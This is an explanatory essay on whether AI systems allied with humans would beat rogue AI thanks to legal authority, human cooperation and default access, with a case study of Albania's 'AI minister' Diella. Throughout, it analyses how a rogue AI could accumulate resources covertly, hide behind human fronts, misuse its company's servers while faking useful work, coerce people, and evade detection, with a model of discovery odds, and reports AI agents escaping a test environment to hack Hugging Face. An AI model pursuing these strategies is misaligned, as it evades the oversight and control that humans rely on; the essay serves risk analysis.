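# Institutional incumbency and legitimacy as advantages for AI systems allied with humans

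## What the incumbency argument says

The incumbency argument is that AI systems that serve humans would win a conflict with AI systems that work against humans, because those that serve humans would start inside banks, courts, firms and government offices.

On 13 July 2025, a New Zealand bank's fraud detection system flagged a $1,000 transaction by a customer who had been buying cryptocurrency. The bank restricted her internet banking, blocked her card and texted her for confirmation. She replied, spoke to staff the next morning and got her access back, according to the Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank fell short in communicating its scam concerns* (2026). An AI system doing that job for the bank could stop payments in the same way under the bank's contract with the customer and, if the police suspected a crime, under a court order as well. To stop the same payment, an unauthorised AI system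 would have to break into the bank's network or find a person to act for it.

### Allied AI, rogue AI and the systems in between

Allied AI is an AI system that acts for humans and accepts their institutions' authority over it. An AI system that commits fraud for its owner acts for a human but is not allied, because it does not accept that authority. One way to meet the second condition is to design AI systems to obey the law, as *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes. A trading system designed this way would not trade on inside information, as some existing systems have. The paper also argues that law slows AI systems down, because a system that has to follow rules written for people works at a speed and scale that people can monitor. Being allied therefore makes an AI system somewhat slower.

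A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues its own aims outside the control of any person or organisation entitled to direct it. This is wider than some definitions of "loss of control", the usual term in AI safety research. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes one from the International AI Safety Report, which requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". A rogue AI, by contrast, may be one that its developer could switch off now if they knew what it was doing. A report summarised in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* found that some definitions of loss of control include failures that current systems already show, while others cover only far more advanced systems. The report proposed three grades: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control.

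Real systems can fall between allied and rogue. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents belonged to OpenAI throughout, but no evidence has emerged that the company meant them to do it. *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026) treats ownership as the important fact, because California knew whom to sue when it took OpenAI to court over the incident in November. Criminal law may be a poorer fit. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that some legal experts think prosecutors would face an extremely high burden because the agents acted autonomously. *They can book trips and manage work projects* (Chesterman, 2026) argues that existing law can deal with many of an agent's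 mistakes, and that the difficulty begins when delegation turns into loss of control.

### The three advantages

An incumbency advantage is what a party gains from already holding offices, property, accounts and contracts when a contest begins. The argument relies on three such advantages.

Legal authority is power conferred by law, such as the power to seize assets, compel evidence, sign contracts or order the use of force. One example is the UK's account freezing order. Under the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, as in force in April 2024, an officer of the police, the tax authority or another listed body can apply for an order if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that money in an account comes from unlawful conduct or that someone intends to use it for such conduct. The officer must be senior or have a senior officer's authorisation. In England and Wales, the application goes to a magistrates'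 court, and the officer can make it without telling the account holder if a warning would hamper later forfeiture of the money. The court only has to find that the suspicion is reasonable. The order can last up to two years and bars everyone who operates the account from withdrawing money. Anyone affected can ask the court to change or lift it, and the court can make exceptions for living expenses or for running a business.

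An AI system could find the suspicious account and draft the application, but only the officer and the court have power in this procedure, so an allied AI always relies on someone else's legal authority. How fast it can use that authority depends on delegated authority, which is permission given in advance to act without asking a superior each time. UK banks have some delegated authority and can delay certain payments without going to court. Payments must usually arrive by the end of the next business day, but amending regulations now let a bank delay a payment when it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by a third party, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *The Payment Services Amendment Regulations 2024 impact assessment*.

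Holding a power is different from using it, though. A law in Singapore lets the authorities issue orders restricting scam victims' banking, and they had issued 12 by 15 February 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026).

The second advantage is human cooperation. Orders work only if clerks, engineers and customers carry them out. People also report things that look wrong and repair what an attacker has broken, often without being asked. Much of this cooperation depends on legitimacy, which is the belief among those affected that an actor has the right to decide. People who believe this comply without being forced or paid.

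Legitimacy and legality can each exist without the other. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank entitled to close customer’s accounts despite her innocence in fraudulent transaction* (2026) describes a lawful decision that the person affected did not accept. A customer had received $1,756 that turned out to be the proceeds of fraud. She helped the bank return it, but the bank closed all her accounts. Its terms allowed it to close accounts without notice if it had good reason, such as a suspicion that someone was using an account for fraud. She called the closure a gross overreaction and complained. Conversely, drivers obey a passer-by who directs cars around a crash before the police arrive, though no law obliges them to.

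A rogue AI could buy some of the same help. RentAHuman, an online marketplace, advertises that AI agents can hire people to inspect a storefront, collect a package or document an event, and claims to have more than 787,000 profiles. But a stranger hired for a specified task has little reason to volunteer a warning or to keep working after the payments stop.

The third advantage, default access, is entry to networks, accounts, data and markets that the gatekeeper grants unless someone objects. When a firm installs an AI system to run its purchasing, the system can have a login, a budget, a company email address and server space from the first day, because the firm vouches for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes access, the channels and resources through which a system can affect the world, from permissions, its authorisations to take specific actions, such as running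 code or opening accounts. The purchasing system receives both together, whereas an intruder with a stolen password has access without permission and can lose it as soon as someone notices.

It is hard to say how large this advantage is now. The same report found that AI models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent computing power. But the tests were published in 2025, and later models have far surpassed the ones tested, so the finding is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. Lopez, who founded the AI Rights Institute, points out that anyone can rent a server and that a simple script can give an agent a cryptocurrency wallet. He imagines an agent that copies itself to a rented server and supports itself with funds that only it controls. He writes that nobody has documented such an agent, but he sees no technical obstacle to one.

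Gatekeepers could also become stricter. In November 2026 the Linux Foundation, which hosts shared software projects, launched the Agent Name Service, a system meant to let others trace an AI agent back to whoever deployed it. If websites and banks required proof of who deployed an agent, anonymous agents would lose much of the access they have now.

### Bypass and takeover

An outsider can defeat an incumbent by going round its institutions or by gaining control of them.

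A rogue AI that tries to get around institutions would start with covert accumulation, which means gathering money, computing power or helpers while hiding who controls them. This need not involve crime. A commenter on the forum question *Who is responsible for shutting down rogue AI?* suggests that a rogue AI might do freelance work or sell software subscriptions, which would be much harder to detect than theft. Where a lease or bank account requires a legal person, the AI needs a front, a person or company that lends its legal identity to a hidden controller.

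The legal scholars Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) treat this kind of hiding in the most detail, in *How to Count AIs*. They compare it to human methods, such as nesting subsidiaries inside one another or impersonating someone else, and judge that starting another copy of an AI model is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity or creating a corporate one. They also argue that even honest users have some interest in keeping their AI agents' actions hard to trace, because they risk liability for those actions. A rogue AI might therefore find plenty of other untraceable agents to hide among.

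The proposed remedy is a new kind of company that AI systems would run and identifiable humans would have to own. It could act only by presenting a digital certificate, so each action would be traceable to an owner. But that owner might be a front for someone else, and the certificate would then identify the wrong person.

Covert accumulation can go on undisturbed during the detection lag, which is the time between the start of a hostile act and its discovery by someone able to stop it. The lag continues if a junior clerk notices a strange payment but can neither halt it nor persuade anyone who can.

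An outside party can take over an institution from inside through infiltration, which means placing or recruiting people, or AI systems, within it to serve that party. If infiltration goes far enough, it leads to institutional capture, in which the outside party controls the institution's decisions while the institution's legal form stays intact. The outside party then gains the incumbent's advantages. A captured court could freeze the accounts of the people it used to protect, and their bank would comply because the order would be genuine.

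The outside party could be a company. The forum post *Could a company overpower nations* describes an AI developer so far ahead that the police and the armed forces depend wholly on its systems, which might be loyal to the company's values or its chief executive's orders. Every contract in that scenario could be lawful. Control could also pass without a plot. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes two routes to loss of control: AI systems may actively undermine the measures that constrain them, or people may passively cede control. An office whose staff approve whatever an AI system recommends could passively cede control without anyone having infiltrated it.

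### The ten cases and their limits

Nobody has yet observed the contest the argument describes, so the evidence has to come from events that resemble parts of it. Four of the cases below involve AI systems, and each tests one part of the argument with much less at stake. The other six are well-documented human precedents, all of them real contests over money, secrets or government.

| Case | Bears on | What it can show |
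|---|---|---|
| Albania's AI minister | Legal authority | Whether a state can pass its authority to an AI system |
| Amazon against Perplexity | Default access | Who decides which AI agents may enter a marketplace |
| The campaign to keep GPT-4o | Human cooperation | Whether people will stand up for an AI system that holds no office |
| The Hugging Face intrusion | Delegated authority | What rules cost the defenders when an attack moves fast |
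| The Bangladesh Bank theft | Detection lag | How long institutions take to stop a transfer |
| Afghanistan, 2001 to 2021 | Legitimacy | What international recognition is worth to a government fighting insurgents |
| North Korean remote workers | Covert accumulation, fronts | How outsiders earn wages from ordinary employers under false identities |
| Ana Montes | Infiltration | How long a spy in a position of trust can escape notice |
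| Mafia infiltration of Italian town councils | Institutional capture | How criminals steer an elected body from outside |
| State capture in South Africa | Institutional capture | How the same thing happens in a national government, and how hard it is to reverse |

Cases like these can show how an advantage works or fails, but they are a poor guide to how often it does. Spies who are never caught leave no public record, so the known cases may understate what the best infiltrators achieve. Defenders' small successes are missing too, since few people write about a bank that turned away a fraudulent customer on the first day.

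The human precedents are limited mainly because AI systems differ from people in ways that affect the contest. A human conspiracy grows by recruiting, which is slow and risks bringing in an informer, whereas an AI system can be copied with its skills intact. AI systems also run faster than people, so a delay that was tolerable against human thieves may give an AI system time to finish what it started. Copies may also share the same aims, in which case the standard police method of offering one member leniency to testify against the rest might fail. This last difference is the least certain. Arbel and colleagues stress that a cluster of AI agents might share identical goals, pursue competing ones or show a mixture of the two.

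All of this also applies to allied AI. A bank or a police force can run many copies of a fast system, so the precedents leave out new strengths on both sides. However, the human steps in an institution's procedure do not speed up in the same way. In the UK, for example, investigators seeking an account freezing order would still have to wait for a senior officer's approval and a court's decision.

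## The arguments for and against the advantage

The incumbency argument builds on a simpler claim that whoever starts with most of the resources will end with most of them. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano worked out when this would hold. His reasoning barely involves courts or police, so it gives a baseline for how well incumbents would do without help from their institutions.

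### Strategy-stealing

Suppose unaligned AI systems, whose aims differ from those of the people who built them, control 1% of the world's resources, and people control the other 99%. The people divide into 99 groups with 1% each. If each group gathers influence as effectively as the AI systems do, then by symmetry each group and the AI systems can expect 1% of all influence in the long run. The 99 human groups together can expect 99%. Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor, who made it for games in which the players divide a fixed total.

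The term "strategy-stealing" comes from the mathematics of two-player games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a plan that guaranteed a win, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that plan. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player cannot have such a plan. The first player only needs to have the same options as the second and does not have to take anything from them.

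In the case of AI, the assumption is that a group of people with resources similar to an unaligned AI's could match anything it did to influence the long-run future, and gain about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later how to use it, as they can with money. Making money is also the easiest strategy to match. If an unaligned AI could earn a fortune by trading shares, an allied AI could trade the same way and give the profits to its owners.

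A majority also has options that a minority lacks. A policy of favouring people who share your values works better the more such people there are. Christiano points out at the end of his post that a large majority can stop what a minority is doing instead of having to match it. Legal authority is an organised way of doing that. For example, a court can freeze a rogue AI's bank account without being as good at trading as the AI.

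The mathematics is much narrower than Christiano's use of it. One of Taylor's theorems covers a specific kind of game, and the other requires the coalition to be a certain size and to know the other players' strategies in advance. Christiano does not claim to have proved the assumption. He thinks it is strictly false, but close enough to the truth that people can act as if it held and then look for exceptions. Wei Dai, a frequent commenter on the post, thought it made more sense as a goal, something for researchers to make true. Christiano agreed that the goal could use a better name.

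### Strategies that only one side will use

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and considers a failure of alignment the most important. If developers can build highly capable AI but cannot make it serve them, the 99 human groups have no AI they can use to match the unaligned 1%. The incumbency argument would not apply either, since it requires AI allied with humans. In a comment, Lukas Finnveden traced most of the other failures to three causes: some goals are easier to gather influence for than others, the contest is not zero-sum, and people want things besides influence.

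If the total is not fixed, a party that can destroy things can bargain by threatening to do so. Christiano imagines a world in which 99% of agents have one set of values and 1% have another. The 1% threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, and the 99% cannot make the same threat. He is unsure how serious this problem is but could imagine it being a big one. People are also easy to threaten because their bodies are fragile. An AI that did not care about human life could threaten to release an engineered plague. The AI would be vulnerable too, because it would depend on complex infrastructure, and Christiano leaves open which side would be more exposed. At present, a plague that killed enough engineers would also shut down the data centres, so the threat is more credible from an AI whose machines can maintain themselves.

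A party that does not care whether the world survives can also use dangerous technologies that others avoid. Christiano thinks this matters less than deliberate attempts to kill everyone. Wei Dai pointed out that the list had no separate entry for people who would build AI for that purpose, and Christiano agreed that such people would have an advantage.

Most people spend most of what they have on living. If the unaligned AI devotes all of its 1% to gaining influence and people devote only a tenth of their 99%, the AI is competing with 1% against 9.9%, and its expected share rises from 1% to about 9%. Christiano expects this to be a one-time gain, and suggests that the majority might recover it by taxing savers.

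Scruples may put allied AI at a greater disadvantage. Some people would refuse to gain resources by cruel or illegal means even if they knew how. Christiano concedes that strong preferences like these probably break the assumption, unless the majority can agree to crush anyone who lacks them. Wei Dai suggested that an unaligned AI might choose a method that caused great suffering so that nobody else would copy it, though Christiano was not sure this was possible. Allied AI has such scruples by definition, and it might have to wait for an officer to approve a transfer of money that a rogue AI would make immediately.

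Wei Dai also objected that users may not understand the long and subtle plans needed to win, in which case an AI that does only what they approve of could not carry those plans out. Christiano replied that the allied AI would search for good plans by methods as effective as the unaligned AI's, to gain influence that its users could direct later. It would not need to watch the unaligned AI and copy it. This helps only if the users are willing to give such a broad instruction and can tell whether the AI is obeying it. A police force that told its AI to gain influence by whatever plan worked best would give up much of the oversight that makes the AI allied.

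An attacker could also target the AI's users instead of the AI itself. If an AI does whatever a particular minister wants, the attacker only needs to change the minister's mind. Ministers could protect themselves by talking to others only under strict controls, but Christiano notes that people may not be willing to accept such limits. A related problem, which he credits to Wei Dai, is that a simple ideology may be easier to spread than a complicated set of values, which would let its holders use persuasion in a way that others cannot match.

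AI systems with simple, explicit goals might also find it easier to work together than people do. They could agree on a compromise and act together, while people argued over how to govern what they had jointly gained. Christiano thinks people could manage this with voting rules, equal shares or even lotteries. He worries less about the remaining items on his list, which are that later generations may want different things, that companies and bureaucracies may pursue ends of their own, and that civilisations like ours may exist inside simulations, where the best strategy could be very strange.

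Concealment gets little attention in the list, though it may be the most important difference between a rogue AI and the institutions it opposes. A rogue AI with 1% of the world's resources could prepare a single disabling attack while those who control the other 99% did not know they had an opponent. Governments and banks cannot hide in the same way, because the public has to be able to find them. The best argument in the incumbents' favour is that a majority can stop a minority with overwhelming force, without copying it, but they could do this only after detecting the rogue AI.

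### The case from property rights

Another argument for incumbents is economic, and it does not require most AI systems to share human aims. It starts from the observation that single agents rarely decide how history turns out, and that markets, bureaucracies and other large systems matter more. A world with advanced AI would probably contain many AI systems of many designs, working in firms that compete for customers.

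Suppose that the AI systems running a shipping company decide to seize a port by force. While they plan the attack, rival companies improve their routes and cut their prices. The police and the armed forces, which specialise in stopping such attacks and have their own AI systems, respond with far more resources than one company has. Other firms support them, even those whose AI systems don't care about people. Theft and violence destroy more wealth than they transfer, so anyone with property gains from rules against them. The shipping company ends up worse off than if it had kept carrying freight.

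If this is right, perfect alignment matters less than many safety researchers think. Most employees work for wages, and employers can rely on pay, supervision and the threat of dismissal. Similarly, a person could employ several AI advisers that would all betray her if they could, and reward whichever first brought her proof that another was plotting. As long as the advisers found it hard to coordinate, none could safely start a plot.

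That might fail if the advisers were copies of one model. Competition restrains agents with different goals, but copies of a scheming model may share one goal, in which case a reward for informing on the others would tempt none of them. Counting firms would also overstate the number of independent actors, since a thousand companies might all rely on the same few models. Defenders of the economic argument reply that society could identify the models that scheme together and exclude them all. They think this is feasible because moderately coordinated schemers would reveal themselves early and often. That seems plausible for careless schemers, but a model patient enough to wait for a good opportunity would leave much less evidence.

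People may also be unable to judge systems far more capable than themselves. Two AI advisers might agree on everything anyone can check within three months but disagree about what a policy will do in five years. One may be lying, and the client cannot tell which. Clients can eventually check most claims, with some effort, so advisers would build up track records over time. In ordinary business, honest advisers should therefore win more clients in the long run. Track records help much less with an irreversible decision, such as whether to give an AI system permanent control of the power grid.

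Property rights can also fail to protect people even when no one breaks the law. Firms run by AI could take most of what people own through manipulative advertising, contracts with unfavourable small print and lobbying for new laws. When English landowners enclosed common land with Parliament's approval, farm output probably rose, but many villagers who had lived off that land became landless labourers.

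The law can also change who counts as an owner. Slaves could not own property, and marriage once gave an English husband control of most of his wife's property. Pensioners keep their property although they no longer work, partly because workers expect to grow old and have elderly relatives. AI systems would have neither of these reasons to protect people whose work they no longer needed.

The economic argument is much better as a forecast for the next few years than as a guarantee, because it holds only if AI systems have differing aims, governments are strong enough to punish an attack, and people still have something to offer.

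### What a rogue AI could force people to do

Incumbents can use the law to compel people. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist since February 2026, has asked, "What coercive power will rogue AIs actually have?" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Rogue AI Agents wreak havoc as concern grows at OpenAI*). That same year, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, as Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) recount in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*.

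Achiam would not be very surprised if a few rogue AIs already existed, though he expects them to be poor at what they do and short-lived unless people help them. He expects there to be many in a few years. He considers a strategy of pure containment or alignment wishful thinking, and wants people to work out how many rogue AIs there might be, what resources they might control and how to detect them. Still, he guesses the outcome will be far less catastrophic than people predict, because loss of control is a matter of degree.

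*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) divides loss of control into three grades by severity and duration. A rogue AI that earns a little money on a rented server would rank far below one that controls a country's payments. Achiam asks what could take a rogue AI from the first position to the second.

ChatGPT Is Eating the World answers that rogue AI agents would have coercive power through software. They could take over the systems behind money transfers, electricity, air traffic control, stock exchanges and health care, and they would understand those systems far better than any human does.

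A rogue AI that controlled software could certainly cause disruption, but getting people to obey would be harder. A blackmailer has to make a demand, which reveals that there is an attacker, and has to convince the victims that the damage will stop if they comply. Meanwhile, engineers can disconnect machines, restore backups and switch to manual procedures. Criminals who lock up hospitals' computers collect ransoms but do not govern anybody. A rogue AI might have more success with a modest demand, such as telling the authorities to leave a particular group of servers alone. That could be enough if it mainly needed time to grow.

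### A base that belongs to a human

Achiam expects rogue AIs to be short-lived unless they have human help. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post by Holden Karnofsky on his blog Cold Takes, had already described what such help might look like. Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems with roughly human abilities coordinate against humanity. The AIs would need property where they could run servers and factories without anyone switching them off. They could recruit human allies through deception, blackmail or a promise of good treatment later, and give them inventions to sell or instructions for making money. The allies would then rent servers and buy buildings. This "AI headquarters" would officially be human property, so the authorities might find it very hard to notice the danger or respond to it.

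In this scenario the incumbents' own rules protect the rogue AI. Police need grounds for suspicion before they can ask a court to freeze an account, and a firm that rents computers to run trading strategies gives them none. The rogue AI also gets default access to data centres, which normally accept customers who pay. It might not need outside premises. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems could exploit security holes in their own company's servers and use the machines for themselves while faking the signs of useful work.

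The scenario is persuasive largely because so many AI copies could run at once. Karnofsky takes his figures from a forecast of computing costs and assumes that human-level AI arrives around 2036. Training such a system takes 10^30 operations, and running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second, so the computation used for training could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. A developer could therefore use its training computers to run several hundred million copies for a year, a number equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

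So many copies would give an enormous advantage to whichever side they served. Karnofsky does not think a balance of power between companies and governments would help, because he is considering AI systems that share goals and cooperate across the world, including many of the systems that people would try to use for defence. His conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. If most AI systems stayed allied with humans, the number of copies would favour the incumbents, who own most of the computers.

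Restricting AI would not necessarily remove the danger. In Karnofsky's other scenario, people run human-level AI on only a tiny part of the world's computers. A single AI that broke into enough servers could make a few copies of itself, recruit a few people and start earning money to rent more machines. It would have little competition for those machines. To an outsider, this might look like a group of people running a quantitative trading business.

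The human allies are a weak point, though. The person who rents the servers can cancel the lease, and the person who holds the bank account can empty it. A rogue AI cannot take either of them to court. It has to keep every ally loyal through payments, threats or persuasion, and each new recruit might go to the police.

Having no rights may also give an AI a reason to fight. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, who wrote *How to Count AIs* with Arbel, argue that present law pushes both sides towards conflict. An AI system cannot own property or enforce a contract, and people may lawfully switch it off or retrain it. An AI with aims of its own therefore has little to gain from peace. People who understand this have a reason to disable the AI before it acts, which gives the AI a further reason to act first. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better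 by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer peace to war. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to own property, make contracts and sue, so that they could profit from trade with people and would lose those profits in a conflict.

Such rights would help both sides. An AI with a lawful bank account would have less need of a front, and its transactions would be easier to trace. But it could grow openly, and a freezing order aimed at unlawful conduct would not apply to its lawful earnings. An AI might accept the rights, get rich and attack once it expected to win. How strongly trade discourages this depends on what people can still offer that an AI could not more easily make or take for itself.

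### Institutions that stop needing people

AI systems could become powerful without leaving people powerless. In Taylor's games one player's gain is another's loss, but economies grow, and a company can become very rich while the citizens around it keep their votes and their homes. Anyone who predicts that AI will disempower humanity therefore has to show both that AI systems could seize vast power and that people would end up with very little. A rogue AI with the wealth of a large company would be a serious problem for the police, but the state could still tax, fight and make laws. An AI that controlled the army or the food supply would leave people with much less power.

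On the other hand, people could lose power without a rogue AI taking it from them. In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this process gradual disempowerment. Governments have to pay some attention to citizens because they need their taxes, labour and military service, and firms need workers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, governments and firms can ignore people with less harm to themselves, even if nobody planned it. Losses in one area can also cause losses in another. For example, firms that no longer depend on workers might use their profits to lobby for laws that weaken people further.

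Even if the incumbency argument were correct, gradual disempowerment could remove the advantage by leaving little that depends on human cooperation. Courts and ministries would still have their legal authority, and the AI systems inside them might obey every instruction.

The change could also be deliberate. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that military and government leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them, and then stage a coup without needing human supporters. Strikes and civil disobedience might have no effect on a government that does not rely on its staff. The leaders of AI projects could also build systems that were secretly loyal to them. A ministry that installed such a system would wrongly believe it was using allied AI.

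A population that had lost its influence would be badly placed to respond to a rogue AI, even with plenty of warning. A rogue AI might therefore wait, or encourage automation, rather than risk a failed attack. How long human cooperation remains an advantage depends partly on how quickly institutions automate the jobs of people who could refuse an order.

### How long a rogue AI would have to stay hidden

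Many of these arguments depend on whether a rogue AI could grow large before anyone able to stop it found out. A small model can give a rough sense of how likely this is, though its inputs are illustrative and do not come from data.

Suppose a rogue AI has a hidden stock of money or computing power that must grow 10,000-fold, for example from $10,000 to $100 million, before the AI can defy the authorities openly. If the stock doubles every three months, it needs log₂(10,000), or about 13.3, doublings, which take about 3.3 years. Suppose also that discovery happens at random, at an average rate of r a year, and ends the attempt. The chance of escaping discovery for t years is then e^(−rt). At a rate of 2 a year, the rogue AI lasts six months on average, and its chance of lasting the full 3.3 years is e^(−6.64), or about 0.13%.

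The incumbents' advantage is less decisive than it looks because an AI system can copy itself, and 1,000 copies might each make an attempt. If the authorities stop each attempt with a probability of about 99.87%, and the attempts are independent, at least one succeeds with a probability of about 73%, even though the authorities catch more than 998 of the 1,000 on average.

The result is very sensitive to the inputs. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the rest as they were.

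| Change to the model | Chance that a single attempt succeeds | Chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13% | 73% |
| Discovery rate of 0.5 a year | 19% | Almost 100% |
| Stock doubles every month | 11% | Almost 100% |
| Stock must grow a million-fold | 0.005% | 5% |
| The size needed doubles every year | 0.014% | 13% |
| First discovery doubles the rate for the other attempts | 0.13% | 0.2% |
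| First discovery exposes all the other attempts | 0.13% | Almost 0% |

With a discovery rate of 0.5 a year, an attempt lasts two years on average before someone finds it, and about 190 of the 1,000 would succeed. The odds depend on the discovery rate multiplied by the doubling time, so faster growth helps a rogue AI just as slower discovery does. If investigators doubled the discovery rate, an AI that doubled its stock twice as fast would have the same odds as before.

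The last two rows matter most for AI, because the attempts might well not be independent. Copies of one model would tend to choose similar banks, fronts and ways of hiding, so investigators who found one copy would know what to look for. If the first discovery exposed every other attempt, 1,000 copies would be far worse off than one, because the first discovery would come after about four hours on average and the whole effort would then fail. Even if investigators learned only enough from the first discovery to double their discovery rate to 4 a year, the chance that any of the 1,000 succeeded would fall from 73% to about 0.2%. Similarity could therefore make copies easier to find, even though it also makes them less likely to inform on one another.

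A rogue AI's attempt also takes longer if the institutions it has to defy are growing. If their growth doubles the size it needs every year, the attempt takes 4.4 years instead of 3.3. If the incumbents doubled their resources every three months, as the rogue AI does, the rogue AI would never catch up. This last case matches the strategy-stealing assumption when both sides use equally good methods.

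A constant discovery rate is unrealistic, since a large stock is easier to notice than a small one. Letting the rate vary does not change the odds if the average over the whole period stays the same. A rate that rose steadily from 0.5 to 3.5 a year would also give a single attempt a 0.13% chance, but it would shift discoveries towards the later stages, when the rogue AI had more resources to resist with.

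In this model, discovery happens when the detection lag ends, so a warning counts as discovery only once it reaches someone who can stop the attempt. A bank with alert staff and excellent software could still have a low discovery rate if its warnings sat unread over a weekend.

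## Albania's AI minister: can state authority pass to an AI?

A rogue AI can act without waiting for anyone, so an allied AI loses time when it has to wait for an officer and a court. A state could shorten the wait by giving an AI a public office, and Albania appeared to do so in September 2025. Its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement, the government's purchasing of goods and services. Tirana Times (2025) reported Rama's claims that bribes and threats would not work on Diella and that tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption".

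Diella began as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. The National Agency for Information Society, which runs the state's digital systems, built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta* (Pérez, 2026).

### What the decrees changed

On 12 September 2025 President Bajram Begaj signed the decree that appointed Rama as prime minister. Its second article made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, Diella, according to AI World. A second decree three days later appointed the rest of the cabinet. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) pointed out that Diella was not on the list.

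The decrees therefore gave Rama an extra duty without giving the software any power. According to DW, Article 100 of the constitution requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person, who can vote in cabinet and take responsibility for the result. If Diella had picked the wrong company for a road contract, Rama would have had to answer for it.

Rama presented Diella more ambitiously in public. On 18 September he gave it the floor in parliament, where an avatar in traditional dress told deputies, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Opposition members walked out. A month later the avatar was still giving visitors to e-Albania simple answers, and DW found no evidence that it had a real part in any decision. Besmir Semanaj, an Albanian IT specialist, called it "just a chatbot". The government had released no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervisors.

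Other attempts to put an AI into office have also needed a person to hold it. In 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to let a chatbot make the decisions, and the businessman Steve Endacott stood for the British parliament as the human representative of "AI Steve". Both lost heavily. If they had won, voters could not have legally forced either man to follow his chatbot's advice.

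### The constitutional challenge

The opposition leader Sali Berisha asked, "Who will control Diella?" and promised to take the matter to the Constitutional Court, Channels TV reported. Thirty-nine deputies of his Democratic Party did so. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or any law, and so bypassed the safeguards for appointing a minister.

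The court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026, almost 13 months after the first decree. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) printed the announcement in full. The judges considered three kinds of case that they have the power to hear:

- They can review acts that lay down general rules, but these provisions affected only the prime minister.
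- They can settle disputes over powers between branches of the state, but the deputies were not a party to such a dispute and had not suffered directly from one.
- They can check whether someone was eligible for a constitutional office, but they found no office-holder to check.

The full reasons followed on 9 November. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court described Diella as a program without legal capacity or rights of its own, used as a tool for processing procurement data. The court also held that Diella was not a ministry, because it had no organisation, assets or liability of its own. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck down the provisions as unconstitutional.

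The government won because Diella, though called a minister, does not hold the office. The decrees remain in force, Rama remains responsible, and he can keep using the system. He was still promoting it two weeks before the ruling, when he told the UN General Assembly that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, as Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reported.

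The judges also held, as a general principle, that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. An Albanian prime minister therefore cannot pass state authority to an AI by announcing it. The judges did not have to decide whether parliament could pass a law giving legal effect to an AI system's output, as some other countries have done.

### The investigation of the agency behind Diella

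While the case was before the court, prosecutors were investigating the people who had built Diella. SPAK, Albania's special prosecution office for corruption and organised crime, suspects Mirlinda Karçanaj, the agency's former director, of breaking the rules on equal treatment of bidders as part of a structured criminal group. It suspects that the criteria in several high-value tenders favoured particular companies, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*. Investigators also suspect that threats and pressure kept competitors out, according to Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI*, which cites the Austrian newspaper Der Standard.

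Karçanaj and her deputy were placed under house arrest. Her lawyers appealed, and the Supreme Court ordered her to report twice a month and barred her from leaving the country instead of keeping her under house arrest, as Gazeta Shqip's *Mirlinda Karçanaj shkon në SPAK* reported on 6 October 2026. She was still under investigation in mid-October, and no court had convicted her. Rama has defended the agency by saying it ended the queues at government offices, which does not answer the allegations about tenders.

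As the inquiry spread, the authorities arrested a businessman, Ergys Agasi, in August over allegations that reach beyond procurement, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). Some critics go further than the prosecutors. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, called Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. The reported suspicions concern how the agency awarded its own contracts, and they do not depend on Diella having chosen any of the winners.

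Even so, the alleged method shows why an AI that nobody can bribe would not have been enough to prevent corruption. Suppose an agency wants to buy 200 servers and requires bidders to have supplied the same agency within the past three years. Only one company qualifies, so an AI that applies the criterion will choose that company. The corruption happened earlier, when someone wrote the criterion, and the AI's reputation for neutrality would make the result harder for losing bidders to challenge.

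An AI's official standing is therefore only as trustworthy as the body that runs it. The agency's staff could change Diella's instructions, its data or the list of bids it received, so an outsider who could influence them could control Diella without breaking into any system. This weakens the incumbency argument, because a place inside the state gives an AI more power to do good, but anyone who controls its operators can use that power too. The prosecutors' case also counts slightly in the institutions' favour, since another part of the same state is investigating the agency.

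### When a machine's output counts as an official decision

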